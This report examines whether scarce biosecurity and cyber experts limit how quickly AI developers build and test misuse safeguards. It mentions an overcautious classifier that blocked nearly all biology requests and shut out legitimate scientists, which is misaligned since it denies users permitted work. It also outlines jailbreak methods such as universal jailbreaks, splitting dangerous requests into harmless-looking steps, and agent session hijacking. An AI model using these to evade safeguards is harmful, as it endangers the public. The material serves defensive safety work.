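# The shortage of biosecurity and cybersecurity experts and how fast AI misuse safeguards can be made ready

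## Misuse safeguards, capability thresholds and the argument about experts

A misuse safeguard is a measure that stops or detects people using an AI model to cause harm. The companies that build the most capable models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, worry especially about biological weapons and serious cyberattacks. Designing and testing a safeguard against either draws on domain experts who understand the attacks themselves: virologists, biosecurity specialists, and people who attack or defend computer networks for a living. Their knowledge is distinct from expertise in AI. If there are too few of these experts, their time may limit how many safeguards developers can get ready at once.

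### Capability thresholds

Developers reserve their strongest safeguards for models that reach a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which the developer's own policy, or a law, requires stronger protection. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two such thresholds, High and Critical, for both biology and cybersecurity.

In biology, a model counts as High if it gives a "novice", meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background, meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. Help that a novice could already have found with the tools available in 2021 does not count. A model reaches the much higher Critical threshold if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can use connected laboratory equipment to engineer a pathogen from start to finish without human intervention.

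In cybersecurity, a model counts as High if it removes existing obstacles to large-scale attacks, for instance by automating a whole operation against a reasonably well-defended target. It counts as Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws ("zero-days") in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or can plan and carry out a new kind of attack given only a goal.

A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, while a Critical model needs them during development. Under the 2025 text, OpenAI must halt development of a Critical model until it has specified what adequate safeguards would be. These rules may change because OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

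Anthropic's policy in 2025 had a similar structure but used different terms. It graded protections by AI Safety Level (ASL). The ASL-3 standard covered misuse for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and theft of the model by sophisticated attackers other than states. Anthropic had to apply the higher standard if a model reached the threshold, or if the company had not yet determined that the model was far enough below it.

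### What the safeguards are and how developers test them

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the safety document for a product that browses the web and carries out tasks for its user, describes a fairly typical set of safeguards. OpenAI trained the model to refuse any help with weaponisation and to give only general answers on dual-use topics, which have both medical and weapons applications. It also added classifiers, smaller AI systems that label a model's inputs or outputs as harmful or allowed. In ChatGPT agent, a fast classifier picks out conversations about biology and sends them to a slower monitor, which determines whether the user sees the reply. On a deliberately difficult test set, the monitor caught 84 percent of the dangerous material, but about a third of what it flagged was not in the dangerous category.

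Software and human reviewers also look for accounts to ban, and OpenAI was building a programme to give vetted customers in biodefence and the life sciences fuller answers than the public gets. *Cyber Safety*, OpenAI's help page for programmers, describes a further cyber safeguard for a later model, GPT-5.3-Codex, in which classifiers detect suspicious activity and send it to a less capable model.

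Developers test these safeguards by red-teaming, which means attacking the system as an adversary would. Sixteen people with doctorates relevant to biosafety tried to get dangerous help from an unreleased version of ChatGPT agent. Of their 179 submissions, 16 exceeded OpenAI's internal limits for biological risk, and the company either fixed the weakness or decided on review that the content was permissible.

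Red-teamers mainly look for universal jailbreaks, single techniques that get past a model's safeguards across many kinds of harmful request. Using non-public information from OpenAI, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found seven that worked on early versions of ChatGPT agent, and OpenAI patched them all. Anthropic also aimed its ASL-3 measures at universal jailbreaks, rather than at narrower ones or at single facts that anyone can look up, such as the chemical formula for sarin.

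The safeguards are meant to prevent uplift, the extra ability a person gains from a model over what other tools, such as internet search, would give. OpenAI measured it by giving people without a biosafety background two quizzes on making anthrax and the toxin abrin, one with search engines only and one with ChatGPT agent as well. The average score on abrin was 44.7 percent without the agent and 50.5 percent with it; on anthrax it was 37.8 percent without and 36.9 percent with. The study was sized to detect only a large effect, so it could have missed a modest one, and participants used a version meant for release rather than a model stripped of its safeguards. In cybersecurity, Irregular's *Model Evaluation*, an outside test of GPT-5.3-Codex, found a notable boost for moderately skilled operators, although the model completed none of the scenarios in Irregular's CyScenarioBench.

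### Why readiness has to come before release

A safeguard is ready for a given threshold when its developer has built, tested and deployed it. The case for doing this before release is clearest for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), an interview with the biologist Steph Guerra, notes that developers cannot enforce safety controls on such a model after releasing it. Guerra's team at RAND, a policy research organisation, found that removing the safeguards from several of these models was trivial and cheap.

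The case is a little weaker for a model that stays on the developer's own computers, because the developer can still patch a classifier or ban a user after release. In its analysis of biological threats for ChatGPT agent, OpenAI assumed that an attacker would have to probe the model for weeks or months, which leaves some time for detection. As Guerra stresses, information is also only one step towards an attack, and the attacker must still obtain materials, build and test the biological agent, and release it. But a later patch cannot take back instructions that a user has already copied, and OpenAI's thresholds concern thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) calls it unacceptable to wait for a biological event before deciding how much protection is enough.

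Release dates therefore depend on lead time, the time from starting work on a safeguard to its readiness. OpenAI's biological safeguards for ChatGPT agent, for example, built on more than a year of earlier work. The company's framework provides for starting work once a model appears likely to cross a threshold, before any formal finding, so the amount of notice depends on how well the company can forecast. In November 2025, in the system card for its coding model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, OpenAI expected its models to cross the High cyber threshold "in the near future". It treated a model as High about three months later. OpenAI may well have begun work on the cyber safeguards before that forecast, so the three months don't measure their lead time. But the interval suggests that a developer who waits for a clear warning may have only about three months to prepare safeguards.

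RAND (2026) cautioned in August that several of the defences it recommends against AI-enabled biological attack would take years to build, test and implement. But its list goes well beyond what an AI company controls, and includes screening orders for biological materials and responding rapidly to outbreaks.

### The first crossings

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model with ASL-3 protections. In July 2025 OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology, its first launch at that level. GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, was the first launch it treated as High in cybersecurity (OpenAI, *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*, 2026). In September 2026 OpenAI designated GPT-6 Astra as Critical in cybersecurity, its first model at that level (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*, 2026).

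Astra is the only case in which the developer concluded that the model had crossed the capability threshold. Anthropic had not determined whether Claude Opus 4 needed ASL-3 protections. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent could meaningfully help a novice, and it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High because the model had passed all three warning tests and the company could no longer rule out the capability. Safeguards therefore need to be ready by the day a developer can no longer rule out that a model has crossed the threshold, which can be well before anyone demonstrates that it has.

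The question now arises with each new model. OpenAI treated both the reasoning version of GPT-5 and GPT-5.3-Codex as High in biology, and it says that it has strengthened its cyber safeguards with every launch since February 2026. The 2025 framework anticipates that developers can reuse many safeguards and that most releases will need few new ones. Still, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before each stage of development and deployment, and acknowledges that the company's requirements slow releases. When it was published in November, OpenAI was holding back a successor model, GPT-6.1 Astra. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* summarises a later proposal by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, that would require every developer to show sufficient safeguards before passing each successive threshold.

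### The argument about experts

If several developers must each prepare safeguards for one threshold after another, any input that they all need and cannot quickly multiply could hold them all up. The argument that domain experts are such an input has five premises:

1. Some of the work of building and testing misuse safeguards needs domain experts.
2. These experts are few, and their number grows slowly.
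3. Part of the relevant knowledge is closed to people without a security clearance, a government's permission for a named person to see classified information.
4. Developers and governments draw on the same people at the same time.
5. Substitutes, such as AI models that grade answers in an expert's place, do not remove the need.

Conclusion: expert time caps the number of safeguard projects that developers can make ready in parallel.

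Each premise has some support. OpenAI found in 2025 that most expert red-teamers lacked the knowledge to judge whether a biological answer was harmful, while most biologists had no experience breaking AI models, so it paired them for the most sophisticated tests. It is less clear how much knowledge is inaccessible. OpenAI has written that nuclear weapons development "cannot be fully studied outside a classified context", but this does not directly apply to biology or cybersecurity, where much of the relevant science is public.

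AI companies and governments have overlapping demand for biosecurity experts. The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) reported in September that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were stepping up their work on biological testing and safeguards. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* lists AISI, its American counterpart CAISI (the Center for AI Standards and Innovation) and Los Alamos National Laboratory among the company's biosecurity partners. In Britain, a new AI Biosecurity Lab will combine £100 million of government money with up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic, as Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reported. This doesn't prove that these organisations all need the same individuals, and a new laboratory may train experts as well as compete for them.

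OpenAI partly replaced expert graders with an older model, which graded long answers about biological threats, and checked its grades against those of a trusted biosecurity expert. OpenAI still needed the expert, but presumably for far fewer hours than grading every answer by hand.

Even if all five premises are true, the conclusion does not follow unless expert scarcity is the binding constraint, meaning the one limit whose relaxation would shorten the lead time. That claim is easy to confuse with the claims that experts are useful, meaning their work makes safeguards better, and that they are scarce, meaning developers and governments want more of their time than they can readily get.

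Suppose a new classifier needs 300 expert-hours (hours of work by a qualified domain expert), which the available virologists can supply in two months, and engineering that takes four months and can be done at the same time. Hiring ten more virologists would not make the classifier ready any sooner, even if virologists are expensive and hard to find. If the engineering took only one month, the wait would depend on the virologists, and each additional expert would shorten it until the engineering became the slower part.

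The published record does not settle which of these cases is closer to real projects. For ChatGPT agent, OpenAI had seven outside experts test the model's biological abilities for three to five hours each, and two virologists from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, spent about ten hours probing it. That is little time compared with a year or more of safeguard work. OpenAI may have needed only a few hours, or it may have wanted many more than it could buy. When the company delayed parts of Astra's development and release in 2026, it said it was doing so to strengthen and test protections and to harden its training systems. It did not mention a shortage of experts, though a company has little reason to disclose one.

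The conclusion also depends on developers holding the standard of readiness fixed. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI promises independent evaluation of its models only "when available and feasible", and outside stress-testing of its safeguards only if high-quality testing is available. Under terms like these, a shortage of experts might never delay a release, because the developer could keep to its date and test less thoroughly.

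## Which safeguard tasks need a domain expert

Building a safeguard against biological weapons requires some knowledge of biological weapons, so the argument's first premise is true in at least a weak sense. The number of projects a small group of experts can support depends on how much of the work they have to do themselves. A handful of virologists could serve many projects if they only had to write a few pages of rules at the start of each one, but very few if they also had to read every doubtful answer.

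The need for domain experts also varies between safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), a brief from an association of AI developers, divides safeguards into five kinds. Developers can keep dangerous knowledge out of a model, for instance by filtering its training data. They can train the model to refuse, monitor users' requests and the model's answers, or restrict who may use it. They can also support defences outside the company, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA.

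Some safeguards require almost no knowledge of biology. Anyone can list sanctioned countries and block their users, although users can get around the block with a VPN. Filtering training data requires much more, because the knowledge of pathogens that helps a model assist with vaccines could also help someone modify a pathogen. Even a careful filter may fail if the model can infer the missing knowledge from the harmless material that remains. The Forum says refusal training and automated monitoring are the techniques in common use, and both require someone to decide which biology is dangerous. Classifiers do most of the monitoring, and the companies have published enough about them to follow one from start to finish.

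### Building a classifier

The division of labour in this table is an inference from what Anthropic and OpenAI have published about their own safeguards.

| Step | Who does most of the work | What the domain expert supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Domain experts | Which stages of an attack matter, and where a model could help |
| Written rules | Domain experts and AI engineers | Where harmless science ends |
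| Training data | AI engineers | Labels for borderline examples |
| Training | AI engineers | Nothing |
| Grading of outputs | AI engineers, using a machine grader | Whether an answer would really help an attacker |
| Red-teaming | Specialists in attacking models | Test questions, and judgement of the results |
| Tuning after launch | AI engineers and account reviewers | Which blocked requests were harmless, and which users look dangerous |

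A threat model describes who might attempt an attack, by what route, and where AI would make a difference. OpenAI developed one for ChatGPT agent with specialists in biosecurity, virology and computational biology, and a wider group of experts reviewed it. They traced how an attacker might acquire or modify a known respiratory virus and collected dozens of techniques involved. A step counted as critical if failing at it would stop an attacker or delay them greatly, many types of attacker had to take it, and AI could play a central part in completing it. Judging how long a failure would delay an attacker requires laboratory experience.

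OpenAI's threshold concerned help to novices, but the experts also identified a danger that a model could help people who were already skilled, and OpenAI added protections against that before launch. Anthropic, too, consulted SecureBio and the consultancy Deloitte, and drew on an expert workshop that the Frontier Model Forum organised, according to Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025).

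The biology in the threat model affects how strong the classifier has to be. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), which describes the method behind Anthropic's classifiers, includes a simple model of an attack that requires N steps. The assumption is that an attacker trying to get past the classifier has a 60 percent chance of a detailed answer at each step, and otherwise gets partial information. The chance of a detailed answer at every step is 0.6 to the power N, which is 36 percent for two steps and about 0.6 percent for ten. The researchers acknowledge that real steps are neither independent nor equally hard. But the calculation shows why an engineer needs a biologist's estimate of the number of steps, because a classifier that leaks fairly often may be good enough against a long project but close to useless against a short one.

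Anthropic assumed that a non-expert would need dozens of answers over weeks or months. It was less sure about an attacker who gets a good plan in one short session and carries it out without further help.

The written rules come after the threat model. Sharma and colleagues call these rules a constitution, a list in plain language of what the classifier should allow and block. Their chemical example allows explanations of high-school chemistry and blocks help with acquiring restricted chemicals. OpenAI sorts biological content into three categories. "Biological weaponization" covers help that is unlikely to have any legitimate use. "High risk dual use" covers any meaningful help with designing, modifying, growing or deploying a self-replicating agent, even for a vaccine. "Low risk dual use" covers general explanations that would not directly enable laboratory work.

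An AI engineer could probably write the rules for requests that are clearly high or low risk. The boundary between them is harder to define, and each developer currently draws its own. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* presents a test of whether models refuse and answer the right biological questions, and recommends steps toward a standard definition of high-risk biology. If developers adopted a common definition, experts would not have to repeat this work for each company.

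### A vaccine question

Suppose a user says that a weakened virus strain is growing poorly in the laboratory and asks how to produce more of it for a vaccine. This is an ordinary problem in vaccine research. As Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) points out, scientists must grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it, and people who want to cause harm know how to make dangerous work look like research.

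When a user asks a model for advice on working with a weakened strain of a virus, an engineer without a background in virology sees a polite question about vaccines. A virologist would want to know whether the advice would work equally well for the strain's dangerous relatives. If it would, the virologist would then consider how much it helps, since the answer might repeat a student textbook or might solve a problem that normally takes years of practice to get past. The virologist can also tell whether the answer is correct, which matters because a confident but wrong answer may set an attacker back. If the user has already asked several other questions, the virologist can see whether the answers give more help together than any one of them does alone.

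Under OpenAI's categories, a general explanation of why weakened strains grow slowly is low risk and available to anyone. Specific instructions for growing the virus are high risk, even if the user has good reasons for asking. The classifier can't verify those reasons from the text, so OpenAI assesses the user's identity and purpose through its programme for vetted customers.

Once an expert has settled a case like this, engineers can turn the reasoning into a rule with examples and apply it to millions of conversations. New borderline cases will still come up, and experts may disagree about them.

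### Training data, training and grading

Engineers generate most of the training data automatically. Sharma and colleagues had a model without refusal training write both harmful and harmless conversations from the constitution, then paraphrased and translated them and turned some into jailbreaks. People trained in biology still take part. Trainers with master's degrees and doctorates in biology helped OpenAI create and validate its evaluation data. The role in an Anthropic job advertisement, reposted by the investment firm Index Ventures, includes developing training data with threat-modelling experts and training the safety systems with machine-learning engineers.

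OpenAI needed biologists to test one of the two layers of monitoring in ChatGPT agent. The layer that didn't need them is a fast classifier that only has to detect biological content. OpenAI tested it on machine-made labels and set it to catch at least 95 percent of that content. The other layer is a slower monitor that has to detect dangerous content. Biologists labelled every example in its test set by hand and calibrated their labels against one another. The examples included earlier jailbreaks that the monitor had missed and borderline cases between high and low risk.

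Engineers can train a classifier without a biologist. They train the output classifier to predict, at each point in an answer, whether the complete answer will be harmful, so that it can stop the model partway through. After learning of a new attack, Anthropic could create a new classifier in 30 to 40 minutes and evaluate it in another hour or two, although deploying it sometimes took days. In one trial, retraining on variations of known attacks cut the success rate of later attacks from 11 percent to 0.53 percent.

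The same retraining made the classifier wrongly block more harmless questions in certain datasets, including a set of graduate-level biology questions. The share blocked across these datasets rose from 17.9 to 21.5 percent. Anthropic expected to fix this by generating more examples of advanced but harmless biology. A machine can write those examples, but someone has to be confident that they are harmless.

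Grading has a similar split. To tell whether an attack worked, a developer has to know whether the model's answer contains useful dangerous information. Sharma and colleagues used a machine grader with a machine-written checklist for each question. The grader had difficulty telling harmless background knowledge from information someone could act on, and some of the highest-scoring attacks scored well mainly because they produced long answers. The researchers believed many of these answers were much less useful than their scores implied.

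A little expert work can nevertheless produce a large test. For one of Anthropic's tests, a biology expert wrote 25 questions of the kind an attacker might ask. Engineers applied known jailbreak techniques to them to produce about 10,000 prompts, about 400 per question, and the classifiers blocked 99.7 percent. But the prompts are all variations on the same 25 questions, so they won't reveal a route to a weapon that the expert overlooked.

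### Red-teaming and tuning

Red-teaming can take far more hours than any other step for which the companies have published figures, and many of those hours don't require a biologist. Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype classifier, choosing them for their available time, red-teaming experience and ethical judgement. About 183 took an active part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total (plausible range about 3,200 to 7,400). They tried to get detailed answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear topics, and nobody found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic had chosen questions that would not themselves be information hazards.

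The attackers could do this without domain knowledge because the questions and the grader supplied it. Most were told which of their answers had passed and could then try once more. A real attacker without scientific training would not have that help. In a later public challenge on chemical weapons, Anthropic reported that 339 people got past the classifiers on the opening question and only four answered all eight. Those four needed about 50 hours each on average, and on the sixth question they received at least 40 rounds of feedback from the grader. Keeping a chemist on hand throughout to give that feedback would have taken, on average, more than a working week per person.

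Attack specialists are also easier to recruit at short notice, because a developer can offer a public reward. TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* reported that Anthropic had paid $25,000 to a researcher who found a universal jailbreak through its bounty programme. Developers can hardly advertise publicly for people to judge real weapons information.

Domain experts also work on safeguards after launch. OpenAI has biothreat experts help review accounts that may belong to someone planning an attack, and Anthropic consults domain experts on whether its classifiers still cover the right topics.

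Domain experts may also help narrow rules that began too broad. When Anthropic launched its Fable 5 model in 2026, the classifiers blocked almost all biology requests and passed them to a less capable model. Over several weeks, the company rewrote the constitution in more detail, asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, then retrained and checked the classifier. Anthropic found that the new version sent about 85 percent fewer biology requests to the less capable model, though it still blocked professional work in virology, toxicology and molecular design.

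The release of Fable 5 complicates the case that a shortage of experts is a bottleneck. Anthropic estimated that waiting for more precise safeguards would have delayed general access by weeks or months. It avoided the delay by starting with a crude rule that required few fine judgements about biology, so some of the work that most needed experts happened after release. The rule disadvantaged students, doctors and scientists with harmless questions. Anthropic did not say how much of the several weeks it spent waiting for expert comments, and engineering and testing also took time.

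### What Anthropic learned in 2023

According to *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023), Anthropic spent more than 150 hours with top biosecurity experts on an early biology project, or roughly six hours a week for six months. The experts defined what kind of information would be dangerous and how accurate it would have to be. They learned to jailbreak the model, used a version without the usual monitoring, and assessed its answers. Anthropic also developed quantitative tests so that it could repeat some of the work without starting from scratch.

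Anthropic found that the model sometimes gave expert-level answers on dangerous topics, though not often in most areas. Changes in training reduced harmful answers, and classifiers made it harder for an attacker to collect all the information needed. From this experience, Anthropic estimated that subject experts and AI experts would together need 100 or more hours in each domain.

One hundred hours is about two and a half weeks of full-time work for one person. That alone would not delay a safeguard by months, unless the experts could spare only a few hours a week. The estimate covers probing a model to learn what it can do, but it leaves out much of the later work on a classifier, such as labelling difficult examples and reviewing accounts. It also assumes simpler models than those of 2026.

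Later work added more kinds of expert task. Anthropic's *Progress from our Frontier Red Team* (2025) covers a year of testing across four model releases. The US government tested nuclear topics separately, and Anthropic ran small trials in which people planned a biological attack on paper, some with a model and some with only the internet. Novices with the newest model did somewhat better, but even the best plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail. Some expert red-teamers saw better knowledge of certain aspects of weaponisation, while others thought the model made too many critical errors to carry an attack through, so a developer who had consulted only one of them might have been misled.

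By mid-2025, OpenAI was drawing on several separate groups of experts for one product, ChatGPT agent. Specialists at Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, helped write questions and marking guides, and specialists at Signature Science, a national-security contractor, tested whether the model could help design new threats. Nineteen scientists with doctorates answered laboratory questions to provide a human score for comparison. Eight members of SecureBio ran their own assessment. The seven outside experts who tested the model's biological abilities contributed between 21 and 35 hours in total.

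Some of this work carries over from one model to the next. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, for example, again compares a model's scores with those of PhD-level experts, and evaluators can reuse the experts' scores as long as the questions remain useful. But someone still has to explore what each new model can do that the old questions don't cover.

### People who can do both jobs

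In June 2025, OpenAI said that most red-teamers know little about biological risk and most biologists have little experience attacking models. This mismatch can make a test overstate or understate the risk. A red-teamer who knows no biology may report an alarming answer that is wrong or available in any library, and may overlook an unremarkable-looking one that solves an attacker's hardest problem. A biologist who asks direct questions may be refused repeatedly and conclude that the model is safe, when a better-disguised request would have worked. SecureBio acknowledged a similar limit in its assessment of a recent generation of OpenAI's models. It had not systematically tested resistance to jailbreaking, so it could not say whether the safeguards would hold against a highly motivated user.

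People who have both biology expertise and skill at attacking models are usually much scarcer than people with either one. If there were 1,000 suitable biologists and one in 50 could also attack models well, only 20 people could do both jobs. These numbers are invented, but the real proportion is probably low because few careers require both skills. The two virologists who red-teamed ChatGPT agent for SecureBio had six and ten years of laboratory experience with dangerous human viruses.

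As safeguards improve, biologists need more training to test them properly. Anthropic's experts learned to jailbreak during the 2023 project, but jailbreaking was much easier then. Anthropic recalls that when it set its ASL-3 standard, almost anyone could find and use a universal jailbreak. By 2025, the few people who broke through all its classifiers in the chemical challenge had each needed at least 33 hours.

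A domain expert and a red-teamer can often replace one person with both skills. This works best when they can divide the task. For example, a biologist can write questions, a red-teamer can use them to look for a way past the classifier, and the biologist can read the answers later. One biologist can then support several red-teamers. In Anthropic's public challenge, a checklist replaced most of the expert review of answers.

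A biologist and a red-teamer can't work separately when the attack itself depends on biology. The Frontier Model Forum warns that a user can get past a filter by splitting a dangerous request into steps that each look harmless, or by spreading it over several accounts. The biologist knows which harmless-looking steps would be enough to make progress, and the red-teamer knows how the classifier is likely to treat each one. They have to work together, so the pair uses at least as many biologist-hours as one person with both skills would.

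OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how a team from UK AISI, a government institute, tested the company's biological safeguards from May to August 2025. The team had expertise in both AI red-teaming and biosecurity. It met with OpenAI about once a week and submitted more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. By the end, developing a universal attack on the full system required sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings.

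A CAISI team also combined expertise in cybersecurity and AI agents when it examined the security of ChatGPT agent. It found two software flaws that at first seemed useless to an attacker. The team combined them with a technique for hijacking the agent and could then take over a user's session in about half of its attempts. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. Someone who knew only conventional cybersecurity might have stopped after finding the two flaws. Teams like these reduce the need for individuals with both skills, but they still need enough hours from both kinds of specialist.

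### Testing in cybersecurity and biology

Cybersecurity experts can automate much of their testing. OpenAI tested ChatGPT agent on more than 100 hacking puzzles, in which the model must retrieve hidden text, and in simulated networks, such as one for a small online shop. An in-house cyber expert rated each puzzle's difficulty, and the company could then run every puzzle 16 times and have software record whether the model succeeded. Anthropic and researchers at Carnegie Mellon University used larger simulated networks of about 50 computers. Experts have to build these environments and replace them when they become too easy, and some intermediate steps remain hard for software to detect. But the same environment can test many models.

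Biology has no equivalent. In a 2026 Financial Times article that The Irish Times republished, Jasper Götting, head of AI research at SecureBio, said that a jump in cyber ability is easy to detect, whereas in biology this would typically take "costly and slow wet-lab experiments". Steph Guerra of RAND explained in the same article that nobody can test biology from end to end, because that would require someone to actually build a bioweapon. Researchers can ask novices to carry out harmless tasks that resemble parts of the process. An expert must then judge how far success at those tasks implies success at the dangerous ones, and no later experiment can check that judgment.

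This difference mainly affects how developers decide that a model has reached a capability threshold, and matters less for testing the safeguard itself. Checking whether a classifier blocks the right answers requires someone who can judge which answers should be blocked, but not a laboratory. Experiments remain relevant because a developer who misjudges what novices can do may block the wrong things.

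Cyber safeguards need the same kind of judgement about what to block. A company's own security staff look for the same weaknesses as criminals, often with the same tools. In Fable 5.1, which followed in September 2026, Anthropic allowed users to search for software vulnerabilities but not to develop exploits, the code that takes advantage of them. Partly because of this change, its cyber safeguards blocked 60 percent fewer harmless requests than before. Testers can use a simulated network to find out whether the model can write an exploit, but not whether a particular user should be allowed to ask for one, because the same code may test a company's own defences or break into someone else's.

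## How few the experts are and how fast their number can grow

The argument's second premise is that domain experts are few and their number grows slowly. People who call these experts scarce may mean that they are few, cost a lot to hire, take years to train, or already have other jobs. Each has a different effect on a safeguard project that lasts only a few months.

A small number of experts limits a project only if developers need a large share of them at once. If 100 people in the world can do a job and all current projects together need 20 of them, no project has to wait. High pay rarely stops a large AI company from hiring experts, but it can stop a non-profit or a government institute. Slow training does not cause a shortage by itself, but it means that training more people cannot end a shortage before the project is over.

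Experts' existing jobs can delay a safeguard even when there are a fair number of them. Suppose a safeguard needs 300 hours of expert work. One expert working full time could finish in about eight weeks, but a university virologist who can spare five hours a week would need more than a year. A project lasting a few months therefore depends mainly on how much time existing experts can take from their other work.

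### People who work with dangerous pathogens

No official register lists the people who can judge whether a model's answer would help someone make a biological weapon. The best American proxy comes from the Federal Select Agent Program, which regulates laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens and toxins, such as ricin and the organisms that cause anthrax and smallpox. At the end of 2024, 8,902 people had the programme's approval to work with these materials, and 230 organisations were registered with it.

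The figure of 8,902 is in some ways too high as a count of possible advisers. Approval follows an electronic records check by the FBI, which does not test knowledge. The check also applies to officials who handle an organisation's compliance, and the total presumably includes technicians. Some of the people counted work only on diseases of crops or livestock. The figure is also too low in other ways, because it leaves out experts in other countries, retired scientists, and virologists who study viruses not on the list.

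The American pool does not seem to have grown much in a decade. Healio's *Labs handling hazardous agents report no accidental transmissions in 2015* (2016) gives 291 registered organisations at the end of 2015 and 4,426 approvals that year. The number of organisations has since fallen by about a fifth, and the programme granted 4,210 approvals in 2024, about 5 percent fewer than in 2015. Neither figure measures expertise closely, because the 2024 approvals include renewals and people approved at more than one organisation, and a laboratory that gives up its pathogens may still employ the scientists who worked on them.

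Even so, several thousand people is far more than one safeguard project has used. The expert groups whose sizes OpenAI published for ChatGPT agent total 50 people, if nobody belonged to more than one group, which is about 0.6 percent of the number on the American register.

On these numbers, several developers could run similar projects at once and still need far fewer experts than the total. If there is a shortage, it must be among the smaller group who understand how an attacker would turn a pathogen into a weapon, can assess a model's answers, have a developer's trust, and have time to spare. Nobody has published a figure for how many people meet all four conditions.

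### What job adverts show

Job adverts give some indirect evidence about this narrower group. For its *Biosafety Red Teaming Specialist* role, OpenAI asks for at least eight years of technical experience with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats. The specialist would shape test questions, check the quality of red-teaming reports, and make the final biological judgement on entries to the company's "bio bounty", which rewards outside researchers. The pay is $158,400 to $320,000 a year, plus company shares.

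In early 2026, Anthropic advertised for a policy manager for chemical weapons and high-yield explosives. Applicants needed at least five years' experience in chemical weapons or explosives defence and working knowledge of "dirty bombs", which spread radioactive material (Sofi, 2026, *The World Has Arms Control Regimes*). The Jerusalem Post, citing the BBC, put the salary at $245,000 to $285,000. By July, Anthropic had 32 openings for people to prevent misuse, some for nuclear or chemical specialists and others for work on financial scams and cybercrime (Axios, 2026, *Help wanted*).

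A BBC story that MyJoyOnline republished put the salary for an OpenAI researcher in biological and chemical risks at up to $455,000. Axios later reported a range of $295,000 to $445,000, and a repost of the advert for *Researcher, Frontier Biological and Chemical Risks* on an investment firm's jobs board lists $310,000 to $460,000. OpenAI probably changed the offer over time.

Much of this salary may pay for AI skills, which are highly paid throughout the industry, rather than for expertise in biology. In another repost of the advert, OpenAI's requirements for the role begin with machine-learning research engineering and the monitoring of machine-learning systems. The advert that most clearly calls for a weapons expert offers a maximum of $320,000.

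The lower figure is weak evidence against the bottleneck argument. If a missing biologist were holding up a major product, each month of delay would cost OpenAI far more than $320,000, and the company could afford to offer much more. But a smaller salary may be enough to attract biosecurity specialists, who generally earn less in universities and government than AI researchers earn in industry. A higher salary would also do little if hardly anyone qualifies for the job.

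Some limits on who can be hired apply at any salary. Cyber Daily noted that the higher-paid OpenAI post was open only to a "US person", which covers American citizens, permanent residents, refugees and people granted asylum. A British virologist without permanent residency in the US could not take the job.

Job adverts are limited evidence. A company may hire someone with less experience than its advert describes, and an open post doesn't show how long the company has been looking or whether any safeguard is delayed until the post is filled. But the adverts suggest where recruits come from. Sofi says people with these backgrounds used to work in defence ministries, national laboratories and international security bodies. A developer that hires one of them probably leaves a vacancy at an organisation that also works on weapons threats.

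### What surveys of cyber workers measure

Cybersecurity has a much larger workforce than biosecurity, and claims of a shortage there are much better known. ISC2, an association that certifies cyber professionals, estimated in 2024 that 5.5 million people worked in the field worldwide. ASIS International's *Cyber Practitioners Look to Become More Strategic, Build Non-Technical Skill Sets* reported that this was 0.1 percent more than a year earlier, after growth of 8.7 percent the year before. According to ASIS International, ISC2 also estimated that the world needed 10.2 million, almost five million more than it had.

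ISC2 measured that gap by comparing the number of people working in the field with the number that survey participants said their organisations needed for proper security, so it is not a count of vacancies. Security staff may well be right that they need more colleagues, but their employers may not intend to pay for them.

ISC2 stopped publishing the estimate in 2025. Its most recent full workforce study (ISC2, 2025) surveyed 16,029 cyber practitioners and decision-makers online in May and June of that year, across North and Latin America, Asia-Pacific, Europe, the Middle East and Africa. ISC2's *Cybersecurity Professionals Navigate Evolving Workplaces While Seizing New Opportunities* (2025) explains that participants had come to see missing skills as a bigger problem than missing people. The share reporting critical or significant skill needs rose from 44 to 59 percent in a year.

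When asked about the causes, 30 percent of respondents said they could not find people with the right skills, 29 percent said they lacked the budget to hire enough people, and 10 percent said they could find suitable people but could not afford them. Money was about as common an explanation as a lack of candidates. A smaller survey by the training company SANS Institute, *SANS Research* (2026), had a similar result. Of its almost 1,000 participants, 60 percent said the wrong skills were a greater problem than too few staff, and 40 percent said the reverse.

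We can learn little from these surveys about the experts that AI safeguards need. ISC2's participants most often lacked skills in AI, cloud security, risk assessment, application security, security engineering and compliance. A hospital that can't find anyone to configure its cloud accounts adds to the reported shortage, but the person it is looking for probably couldn't tell whether a model's chain of three software flaws would defeat a well-defended browser. Too few people can make that judgement to affect a survey of the whole profession, so they could be scarce or available whether the profession as a whole has a shortage or a surplus.

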